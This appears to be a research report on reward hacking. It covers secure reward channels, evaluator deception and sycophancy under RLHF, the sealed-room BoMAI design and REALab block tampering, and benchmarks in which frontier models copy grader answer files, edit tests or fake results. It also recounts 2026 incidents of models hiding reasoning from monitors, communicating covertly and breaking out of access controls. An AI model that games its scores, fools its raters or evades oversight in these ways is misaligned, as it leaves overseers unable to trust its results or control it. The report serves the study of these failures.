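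Checking answers afterwards can change the ranking too. Suppose a reliable auditor re-examines a random share *k* of the accepted answers, and the agent loses its reward of 1 and pays a fine *F* for each wrong one. An accepted wrong answer is then worth 1 − *k*(1 + *F*) on average. Without a fine, the auditor must check more than 57% of accepted answers for honest attempts to beat constant persuasion, but with a fine of 9, checking 6% is enough. Deterring the mixed strategy takes more, because an accepted wrong answer must be worth less than 0 on average. That requires checking more than 10% with a fine of 9, and without a fine even checking every accepted answer only produces a tie. The auditor must also be harder to persuade than the evaluator, or the agent can win over both.

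### Fooling, pleasing and bargaining

In the example, the agent fools the evaluator into thinking that wrong answers are right. It could also please the evaluator, such as by flattery, or use bargains and threats, like the robot that held its owner's records hostage. An evaluator who gives in to a threat may see nothing good in the work, and chooses the verdict only for its consequences.

An agent restricted to text can't give an evaluator gifts or use physical tricks such as taping a camera lens. It can still fool the evaluator with an invented quotation, or please them with flattery, agreement and a charming style. The restriction limits bargaining and threats the most, because an agent that only writes can't directly help or harm anyone outside the conversation. It can still bargain with information, for example by withholding the second half of a useful answer until the evaluator gives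 the first half full marks.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) consider blackmail in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, a longer treatment of their sealed-room agent. The agent could threaten the operator with damage in the outside world unless it gets a high reward. It would have no reason to call the threat off afterwards, since it doesn't care what happens outside. They answer that the agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. An operator who feared the threat could do nothing, so the threat would hardly be credible.

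This answer depends on the room, because an assistant with an email account also produces only text but can send it to people who will act on it.

### How rarely a proxy is safe to maximise

In the worked example, constant persuasion scores higher than honest attempts on acceptance (0.70 to 0.32) but lower on correctness (0 to 0.30), so acceptance and correctness are a hackable pair as Skalse and colleagues define it. Their main theorem shows how hard such pairs are to avoid. If the agent may choose any policy, including any randomized policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions is constant and so ranks all policies equally.

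In their cleaning robot example, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can clean rooms with some probability. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. The attic-only robot therefore scores higher on the proxy even though its true reward is lower.

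The general proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. If small changes in every direction are possible, two such sums can agree about all of them only if they are essentially the same. Restricting the choice to policies that the proxy already rates as nearly optimal, or to nearly deterministic policies, doesn't avoid this result. But if the set of policies is finite, some useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists.

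The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A language model samples its words from probabilities that training adjusts in small steps. This is closer to the case where every policy is allowed than to the case with a finite set of policies, although no network can represent every possible policy.

The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never find either of them. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would score badly on dishwashing and very well on what people want. Such a policy makes the proxy hackable but not dangerous. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee against hacking, but it doesn't show how often hacking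 will happen or how bad it will be.

Skalse and colleagues call the line between tampering and other ways of gaming a reward "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if its effects showed up in the state. That is true, but the two differ in practice. An engineer can lock the register that holds the reward without knowing what good work looks like, whereas penalising persuasive wrong answers requires some way of telling which answers are wrong.

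### An evaluator who sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more specific result about evaluators with incomplete information, such as someone who rates a chatbot's answer without having seen the web pages it read. The evaluator in the paper's model is otherwise close to ideal. They form a belief about events from what they observe, and tend to prefer the option with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything, so even with unlimited comparisons, it learns how good the events look to the evaluator.

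Let *G* be the true value of a course of events and *L* the value that the evaluator expects after seeing the observations. The evaluator can be wrong in either direction:

- overestimation error = max(0, *L* − *G*)
- underestimation error = max(0, *G* − *L*)

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy has a higher average overestimation error and also looks better on average. In *overjustification*, it has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true value, because the agent gives up too much of that value to show that its work is good. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends an hour taking an adviser through last week's work in detail, when fifteen minutes would have been enough and the rest could have gone to planning.

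Their theorem compares a policy that is truly best with a policy that looks best. If neither policy is best by the other standard, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is a simple identity, which holds for every policy:

average *L* − average *G* = average overestimation − average underestimation.

Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the average of *L* and lowers the average of *G*, so the left side goes up. The right side must go up by the same amount, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. In the worked example, honest attempts look better than they are by 0.32 − 0.30 = 0.02, which is 0.035 of overestimation minus 0.015 of underestimation. Constant persuasion looks better than it is by 0.70, all of it overestimation.

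The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It needs no assumption about the agent's intentions.

Two software examples show how the evaluator's expectations determine which failure occurs. In one, an agent has to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for computing on graphics cards, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can attempt the installation normally, skip it, or use a command that attempts it but discards any error messages. A log that doesn't mention CUDA might mean the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely, training favours discarding the errors.

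A more suspicious evaluator would remove that incentive, but suspicion creates a different bad incentive in the other example. There the agent has to install NumPy, a mathematical library, and a successful installation normally produces no message. If the evaluator takes silence to mean that the agent skipped the job, training favours a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. So telling evaluators to be more suspicious in general may replace deceptive inflation with overjustification. When Lang and colleagues trained agents in simulations of both examples, the agents' behaviour changed at almost exactly the levels of suspicion that the theory predicted.

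If the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about its consequences, the gap between apparent and actual performance disappears on average. For example, an evaluator who knew that every answer was persuasive but wrong would accept none of them. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and it is even harder to achieve during training because the policy changes with every update.

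A more practical fix is to give the learning algorithm the beliefs the evaluator forms from each observation. In four test cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the informed version found it in three, one of them by luck. The informed version failed in the CUDA example because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how much the evaluator would mind the suppression.

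The model leaves out agents that describe their own results, such as an AI asset manager that tells a client that losing investments are growing. It also leaves out pleasing the evaluator, because its evaluator cares only about the true value of what happened. The theorem is therefore about fooling the evaluator through what it can't see. An agent that can also argue has another way to fool it.

### How training amplifies a taste for agreement

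The theory of pleasing is most developed for *sycophancy*, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* as endorsing a user's false belief. They work out when RLHF makes it more common. Their base model assigns a probability to each possible answer. An idealised version of training multiplies each probability by exp(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

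Suppose the base model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correcting answer. Agreement rises to 40% with *β* = 1, 65% with *β* = 2 and 83% with *β* = 3. Training has only shifted probability towards answers the model already gave. If the base model agreed just 1% of the time, the same reward would raise agreement to less than 3% with *β* = 1, so a model that seldom agrees with false claims before training is less exposed.

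Sycophancy rises exactly when the average of exp(*βr*) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. When optimisation is weak, this amounts to comparing average rewards. But under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make sycophancy rise even if correcting answers have the higher average reward.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the raters. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing one, then average these over all pairs. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, the learned reward favours agreement on average if and only if the mean log-odds are positive.

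A majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee that the learned reward will favour agreement, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds in favour of agreement are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

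These results assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, so Shapira and colleagues also tested the prediction on real reward models. They took prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the others.

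Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above the base model's level. In the 20% example, that penalty is exactly one point. Agreement is hard to detect because it can be implicit or conveyed through selective emphasis. A detector is another imperfect evaluator, and training against it may teach the agent to exploit its mistakes.

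Raters may reward agreement with a user's false belief for more than one reason. Some may not share the belief but find the agreement supportive, in which case the agent is pleasing them. Others may share the belief and think the answer is correct. This is closer to fooling them, although the agent only has to confirm a mistake they have already made.

### The four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a metric can break its connection to a goal. A secure channel does little to prevent most of them.

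| Kind | How a verdict comes apart from quality | What a secure channel prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest verdicts also selects for lucky errors | Errors in transmission, but not the evaluator's own |
| Extremal | Optimisation produces unusual work, for which the evaluator's habits no longer suit | Nothing |
| Causal | An intervention raises the verdict without raising quality | Direct changes to the stored score |
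| Adversarial | An agent with other aims exploits the metric | Attacks on the channel |

Regressional failure is often mild. The essay with the highest mark is probably worse than its mark suggests, but still likely to be better than most. Majka and El-Mhamdi found that heavy-tailed errors are the exception, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar result.

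A secure channel stops one version of the causal kind but not another. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who raises students' grades by changing the records, which does nothing for their learning. When an AI agent does this to its own score, it is register tampering, which a secure channel prevents. In the other version, the agent intervenes on something between the goal and the metric, which for an evaluator is the belief about the work. Quality normally shapes the belief and the belief shapes the verdict, so an agent that can produce the belief directly doesn't need to do good work. A secure channel doesn't prevent this, because the channel begins only after the evaluator has formed the belief.

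In a third version, the goal and the metric share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Training then produces longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial failure includes the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India. The British authorities supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it. Each payment was for a real dead cobra, so more careful bookkeeping would not have stopped the breeding.

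The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category seems too broad to be very useful. This is a drawback when analyzing security, because the category includes both agents that rewrite their reward register and agents that persuade a rater, and a secure reward channel stops only the first kind.

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* didn't expect its experiments to capture adversarial failure, because the models it used weren't capable enough to actively manipulate the proxy. It warned that the patterns it had measured might break down once models could do so.

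### A sealed room with the evaluator inside

Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), the agent in Cohen and colleagues' sealed room, is the most fully worked-out design with something like an unhackable channel. It works in episodes of a fixed number of steps. They call it myopic because it chooses its actions to maximise its reward in the current episode only.

The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button that opens the door. Before the door opens, the computer ends the episode and sets the reward for each remaining step to 0. Nothing the agent does can therefore affect the outside world until its rewards for that episode are settled, so even a plan certain to give it control of the world afterwards would add nothing to the total it is trying to maximise.

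The agent will behave accordingly only if it believes this. It learns a model of the world from experience. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory cell that stores its reward, the agent can't tell from experience whether the reward is the number in the cell or the number the operator types. An agent that concludes it is the number in the cell has a reason to plan to change that number after the door opens.

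Cohen and colleagues' solution is to penalise models for the memory they use to simulate what happens during an episode, while allowing unlimited memory for simulating what happens between episodes. Tracking the outside world while the door is shut takes extra memory but doesn't make a model more accurate, because no information can leave the room. Their key assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model in which the agent's rewards depend on its effects outside the room will use more memory than a perfectly accurate model needs.

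Given this assumption, they prove that the agent will probably, from some point on, use only *benign* models. In a benign model, an episode's rewards don't depend on any outside event that the agent's actions in that episode caused. The probability approaches 1 as the memory penalty becomes more severe.

The result describes what happens eventually, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments about the period before that. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and the algorithm would take far too much computation to run. Their evidence for the memory assumption, which they present as preliminary, comes from ten simulated environments on a public leaderboard, where successful agents in larger environments tended to have wider neural networks.

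None of this protects the operator, who is inside the room. A model in which flattering the operator raises the reward still counts as benign, because the effect never passes through the outside world. If flattery works on this operator, learning a more accurate model will help the agent use it. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as a human mentor who demonstrates the task. But the reward is the operator's approval, so an agent could meet that standard with work that is more convincing than the mentor's but less correct.

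Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent may deceive its operator, but they don't consider this failure dangerous, because people can notice it and try again. If a convincing proposal turns out to be faulty, a team of operators can respond to the agent's next proposal by starting a new episode and asking for the best argument that the new proposal will fail. What they learn makes them better judges of the proposal after that.

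This process requires someone to discover the first fault, which may be expensive, because an operator who leaves the room convinced by a faulty engineering design may build it. The theorem shows that the agent would gain nothing by aiming at this outcome, but the design would be no safer.

They also suggest two variants that make it harder to win undeserved approval. In one, two agents in the room argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and the operator decides the winner. Both agents lose if the door opens before the debate ends. They hope that a false argument is less likely to convince anyone when a capable opponent is looking for its flaws.

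In the other variant, the operator gives no reward. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and states how likely it is. The agent tries to choose text that will make these forecasts accurate, as measured by a logarithmic score. If the event happens, a forecast of 90% scores about −0.11 and a forecast of 10% scores about −2.30. Convincing the operator of something false will usually make the forecasts worse, so the agent has much less reason to do it. Cohen and colleagues would still keep this agent in the sealed room, because outside it the agent would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

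## Experiments in which the agent can reach its own reward

The guarantees for the sealed room assume that nobody has tampered with the computer holding the reward. Other researchers have instead put the reward, or the code that computes it, within the agent's reach. Their results give some idea of how much misbehaviour a secure channel would prevent.

### Apples and blocks

In REALab, the simulated world built by Kumar and colleagues, an agent can change its reward by moving the two blocks that store it. Each update resets only one block, so moving the other, the base block, has a lasting effect.

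In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents in REALab on a task called Unlock Door. A large room contains small apples worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10 points. Taking that apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The researchers tracked the true score separately. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading on the blocks ever differed by more than 10 from the feedback they had sent.

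An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which took its reward from the blocks, tampered in 78% of episodes and averaged a true score of 1.0. It typically went straight to the blocks and carried them elsewhere, ignoring the apples. The agent was maximising the readings, and moving the blocks could produce far larger readings than the apples could.

For comparison, Uesato and colleagues trained a similar agent that received the true reward through a channel it couldn't tamper with. It averaged 14.8, so in this world securing the channel raised the score by nearly 14 points out of 15. The agent still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by bumping into them, since it had nothing to gain from moving them.

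They also tried punishing tampering. They trained a neural network to recognise it, subtracted a penalty from the reward when the network's output indicated tampering, and ended the episode if the estimated probability of tampering passed 50%. The network caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each one a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without ending the episode.

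Language models have since produced a similar result. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites work on monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When developers include the monitor's judgement in the training signal, the model can learn to disguise its reasoning and keep cheating.

### Decoupled approval, step by step

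Uesato and colleagues' own proposal leaves the blocks within reach but changes what the agent learns from them. It combines two ideas.

The first is to train on *approval*. A supervisor scores how good an action is, taking its long-term consequences into account, instead of rewarding what has just happened. At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest expected approval and ignores later scores. It therefore has no reason to cross the room to reach a block, though it does have a reason to tamper if one is already within reach. Consistent with this, the approval agents gathered apples until they came across a block, threw or carried it to get a high reading, and otherwise continued with the task.

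The second idea, *decoupling*, deals with the blocks that the agent meets on its way. At each step:

1. The agent looks at its situation and assigns a probability to each action it could take.
2. It draws one action from these probabilities and carries it out.
3. It draws another action, the *query*, independently from the same probabilities. It doesn't carry this one out.
4. The supervisor scores the query, and the software writes the score to the blocks.
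5. The agent reads the blocks, which the action from step 2 may have disturbed.
6. The training algorithm uses the reading to make the query, not the action taken, more or less likely in future.

Suppose the agent has only two actions. Picking an apple deserves an approval of 1. Pushing a block deserves 0, but adds 10 to whatever approval the agent reads. Without decoupling, the agent reads 1 after picking an apple and 10 after pushing a block, so training favours pushing.

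If the agent pushes a block with probability *p*, then with decoupling its average reading is 1 + 10*p* when the query is about the apple and 0 + 10*p* when the query is about pushing. When *p* is 0.5, these averages are 6 and 5. The average for the apple is one point higher for every value of *p*, so training favours the apple even while the agent is still tampering half the time.

The general proof applies to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Write *δ*(*k*) for the supervisor's approval of query *k*, *c* for the corruption that the agent's action adds, and *g*(*k*) for the adjustment to the network that would make *k* more likely. (Formally, *g*(*k*) is the gradient of the logarithm of *k*'s probability.) The update is proportional to the reading times *g*(*k*), and its average is

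average of [(*δ*(*k*) + *c*) × *g*(*k*)] = average of [*δ*(*k*) × *g*(*k*)] + (average of *c*) × (average of *g*(*k*)).

The last term splits into a product because the corruption depends on the action taken, and the agent drew the query independently of that action. The average of *g*(*k*) is zero because the probabilities must add up to 1. The corruption therefore drops out, and the average update is the same as if nobody had touched the blocks. Individual updates still contain the corruption, which can make learning noisier.

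Independence at each step is not quite enough for Q-learning, a method that estimates a value for each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent's habits change during training, and when it often pushes blocks, it also often asks about pushing them. High readings then tend to coincide with queries about pushing, although the queries don't cause them. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving rarer queries larger updates.

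They tested the correction on a two-action problem like the one above, with 100 training runs for each method. With the correction, 98% of runs favoured the right action more than 80% of the time. Without it, 15% did, and with no decoupling at all, none did.

| Agent in Unlock Door | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
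| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward by a secure route | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling roughly halved tampering under Q-learning and cut it by two-thirds under policy gradients, to the level of the agent with a secure reward. However, most of the improvement over the ordinary agent came from approval alone. Uesato and colleagues warn against relying on approval alone, because its benefit depends on how often the intended task brings the agent near a chance to tamper. An agent that issues high-level instructions might set off a long sequence of tampering with a single action.

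### An evaluator that cannot be wrong

REALab excludes evaluator error by design. Kumar and colleagues assume "accurate feedback", meaning that whatever the supervisor sends represents what the designers really want. Only the blocks can then make the agent's reading of that feedback wrong. In the decoupling experiments, the supervisor was a neural network that had learned the task from true rewards, and the agent could not manipulate it by rearranging the apples.

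Kumar and colleagues intend the blocks to represent people as well as memory chips. Moving the base block, for example, could stand for a lasting change in what a user prefers. But the blocks can only shift the feedback by a fixed amount, either briefly or permanently. They can't raise the score of only one action, as a persuasive argument for a wrong answer does.

The proof for decoupled approval has the same gap, because it requires the corruption to be the same for every query. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback on queries about themselves, break this assumption. A persuasive wrong answer seems to be one of these, because a rater has to read the answer to score it and is therefore exposed to its argument even if the agent never gives that answer to anyone else.

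Decoupling should work better against influence that raises all of a rater's scores equally. If an assistant's flattery leaves a user in a generous mood, the user will be generous about every query, and the effect cancels out as the ten points did.

Decoupling may also make an honest supervisor's job harder, since the supervisor has to judge actions whose results nobody will see.

Another limitation suggests that REALab understates the problem with human evaluators. Its agents could solve their tasks without knowing that the blocks existed. When the blocks were too far from the apples, the agents didn't explore enough to discover tampering, so the researchers had to move the blocks closer. An assistant that talks to its rater learns how the rater responds just by doing its task, without such help.

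### From flattery to editing the reward code

A language model can influence its reward without changing any code if its developers let it grade its own work. Africa and Ting tested this on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using three tasks. When the models' own grades set their rewards, the grades rose substantially without a matching gain in accuracy, especially on ambiguous tasks such as summarising. The grades were less inflated when they did not affect the reward, though some overconfidence could remain. A secure channel would not have helped, because the grade was a permitted output and the channel would have delivered it unchanged.

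In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that learns mild forms of gaming will go on to tamper with its reward. They trained language models on a sequence of tasks that rewarded gaming. Early tasks rewarded agreeing with a user's political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the models access to a copy of the code that computed their reward, which they had not trained the models to edit.

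A model that had gone through the whole sequence rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In 7 of those trials, it also changed the tests that might have exposed the edit. A control model, trained only to be helpful, never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times.

Denison and colleagues also found that retraining a model not to game the early tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it, and that adding ordinary harmlessness training to the sequence didn't prevent it.

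The model rewrote its reward code very rarely, and the researchers had designed the sequence of tasks to encourage gaming. Still, the experiment links pleasing an evaluator to reward tampering, since the training began with the first and in a few cases led to the second. A secure reward channel would have blocked the edits to the code, but the model could still have earned reward by pleasing the evaluator and would have learned the same things from the earlier tasks.

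### Frontier models and the tests they can reach

By 2025, models were exploiting their tests without special training to do so. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 and similar behaviour by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. o3 hacked its reward on tasks that measured running time or other aspects of performance, where a model can change the measurement instead of improving the program.

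Evaluations normally happen after training, so these models were not learning from the scores they exploited. The test score stands in for the reward, and the results show tendencies the models already had before the evaluation.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured such habits in 13 models. Each worked in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) with a command line, Python and a 15-minute limit. The tasks were of four kinds: processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs, and reconstructing datasets from fragments. The instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. Thaman added no deliberate traps, but followed the common practice of leaving grading scripts and related files where the agent could find them.

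In one log task, the agent had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte file. Doing this honestly took about eight steps. In one run, o3 found an index file meant for the grader and copied the identifiers from it in two steps. In a data task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and saw that the script never opened the trained model. The agent submitted an empty model file with plausible invented results, which passed the visible checks.

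The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one exploit for nine of the models. The first five columns of figures cover the standard tasks.

| Model | Data | Logs | Speed | Fragments | All standard | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
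| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 4.2 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3 | 7.5 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 10.2 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 12.1 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, share an architecture and initial training. Developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero exploited its tests about 23 times as often. Thaman treats this as strong evidence about reinforcement-heavy training but not as a clean test, since their later training also differed in other ways.

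The hard variants offered the same shortcuts but required more honest work: an honest success took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model in the table took the shortcuts more often on these variants than on the standard tasks. The exploit rate also jumped when tasks formed a chain of five steps, and in every family the fifth step is the first that the agent can't check for itself. Both patterns fit the incentive in the earlier worked example, where an agent earns the most by solving what it can and gaming the rest.

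*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, supports the same conclusion. Agents in its programming tasks can hard-code the expected answers or change the tests. They did this much more often on a handful of ambiguous problems. In some of these, the tests required an arbitrary output that the problem statement didn't specify. What an agent should do with such a problem is debatable, so the benchmark reports these results separately.

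In Thaman's benchmark, models that showed their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, usually by citing efficiency. One model planned to change a benchmark's settings to make its program look faster, and reasoned, "This is simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm."

Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model Thaman tested, is now several versions old, and its clean record on standard tasks has not carried over to its successors on other tests. Rogero reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. METR also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on its main set of software tasks. It is unclear whether greater capability itself leads to more reward hacking. Rogero cites three comparisons. In two of them, more capable models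 reward hacked more, with one company's models as an exception in each. In the third, more capable models reward hacked less.

### Which exploits would a secure channel stop?

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) gave agents the task of improving a machine-learning program, with the script that scored the program in the same folder. It compared four arrangements: no protection, a scorer the agent couldn't affect, a block on reading the test data during training, and both protections together.

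The experiments began with two scripted attacks, one that changed the scorer and one that trained on the test data. With no protection, both succeeded every time. Protecting the scorer stopped the first attack completely and had no effect on the second. Blocking access to the test data stopped only the second, so both protections were needed to stop both attacks.

They then let agents based on two small models, TinyLlama and Qwen, work without any instruction to cheat. The agents changed the scoring in half of the episodes. Protecting the scorer reduced successful tampering to zero but increased running time by roughly 25–31%. None of these agents tried to train on the test data. The one-half figure pools two agent designs and is weak evidence about stronger systems, but the scripted attacks show clearly that protecting the scorer and protecting the answers prevent different kinds of cheating.

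The next table sorts the exploits by whether a secure channel would stop them. It includes an audit by the software company Cursor, which Rogero describes. Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real programming problems, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out. The rates have different denominators, so they can't be ranked.

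| What the agent does | How often | Who measured it | Does a secure channel stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the blocks that hold the reward | 78% of the ordinary agent's episodes | Uesato and colleagues | Yes |
| Rewrites its reward code | 45 of 32,768 trials | Denison and colleagues | Yes |
| Edits the scoring script | Half of episodes | Atinafu and Cohen | Yes |
| Changes scoring code, tests or settings | 19% of exploits | Thaman | Yes |
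| Invents intermediate results or skips required steps | 31% of exploits | Thaman | No |
| Takes answers from files near the task | 24% of exploits | Thaman | No |
| Satisfies a lax format check, tailors its work to visible tests, or disrupts the grader | About 26% of exploits in total | Thaman | Only the disruption |
| Looks up a known solution | 63% of one model's successes | Cursor | No |
| Overrates its own work | Substantial inflation | Africa and Ting | No |

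Thaman classified all the exploits from a single benchmark, so we can roughly estimate the share that a secure channel would have stopped. It would have stopped the 19% that were tampering, plus any attempts to disrupt the grader. Thaman doesn't count those attempts separately, so the total is between 19% and 45%, and at least 55% of the exploits would have remained.

Thaman's experiment with defences supports this estimate. The defence closest to securing the channel put the grading files in protected storage and made the grader reject badly formed submissions. It cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 3.8%, so more than half of the exploits survived, even though the stricter format checks also blocked some that a secure channel would allow.

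Three other defences worked on different links. Hiding files that the task didn't require cut the rate to 4.1%, checking each intermediate step cut it to 4.4%, and randomising file names or intermediate values cut it to 5.2%. All four defences together cut the rate to 0.8%, while the success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. Thaman expects such gains to shrink as models find subtler exploits.

Taking answers is closest to fooling, though it doesn't fit neatly into either side of this report's distinction. The agent alters nothing in the channel, and the answer it submits may be correct. The score is undeserved only because the evaluator takes that answer as evidence that the agent solved the problem. The remedy is to keep the answers secret from the agent.

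Several of the 2026 incidents that Rogero collects are of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then tried to find the answer key online and decode it. Anthropic documented two successes and sixteen failures. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked one route to solutions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried other commands.

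*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that improves its own software keeps its changes from one round to the next. An edit that weakens a check can therefore stay in place and combine with later edits, whereas most benchmarks start each task with a fresh copy of the scorer.

Access controls can also fail, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. According to Rogero, models in training exploited an internal software-management system for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company revoked the models' access, repaired the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon after, they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI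 models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

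## Experiments with human raters

Even if access controls keep an agent away from its scoring code, a rater can still read a wrong answer and believe it. Wen and colleagues measured how often this happens and whether RLHF makes it more common. They tested the question-answering assistant described at the start and a second assistant that writes programs.

### Three rewards and two tasks

An output in their study can get three different scores:

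- *Correctness* is the intended reward: whether the answer is right or the program works.
- The *human rating* is the verdict of one person working against the clock.
- The *training reward* is the proxy that replaces the human rating during training.

A training reward built to imitate people shares their weaknesses, so researchers predicted that an agent that learned to exploit it might also mislead people it had never encountered. But exploiting a reward doesn't always mislead people. For example, the summaries that exploited ROUGE would not have fooled any reader.

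The programming problems come from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic exercises. Each exercise has 34 tests on average, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

For the document questions, the researchers tried two reward models. The task-specific one imitated how people in an earlier study, who had no time limit, judged similar arguments. The general one learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two models and choose the better answer.

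The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests. This crude rule correlated with the raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as the raters correlated with one another (0.63). True correctness correlated less well with the raters' verdicts (0.49).

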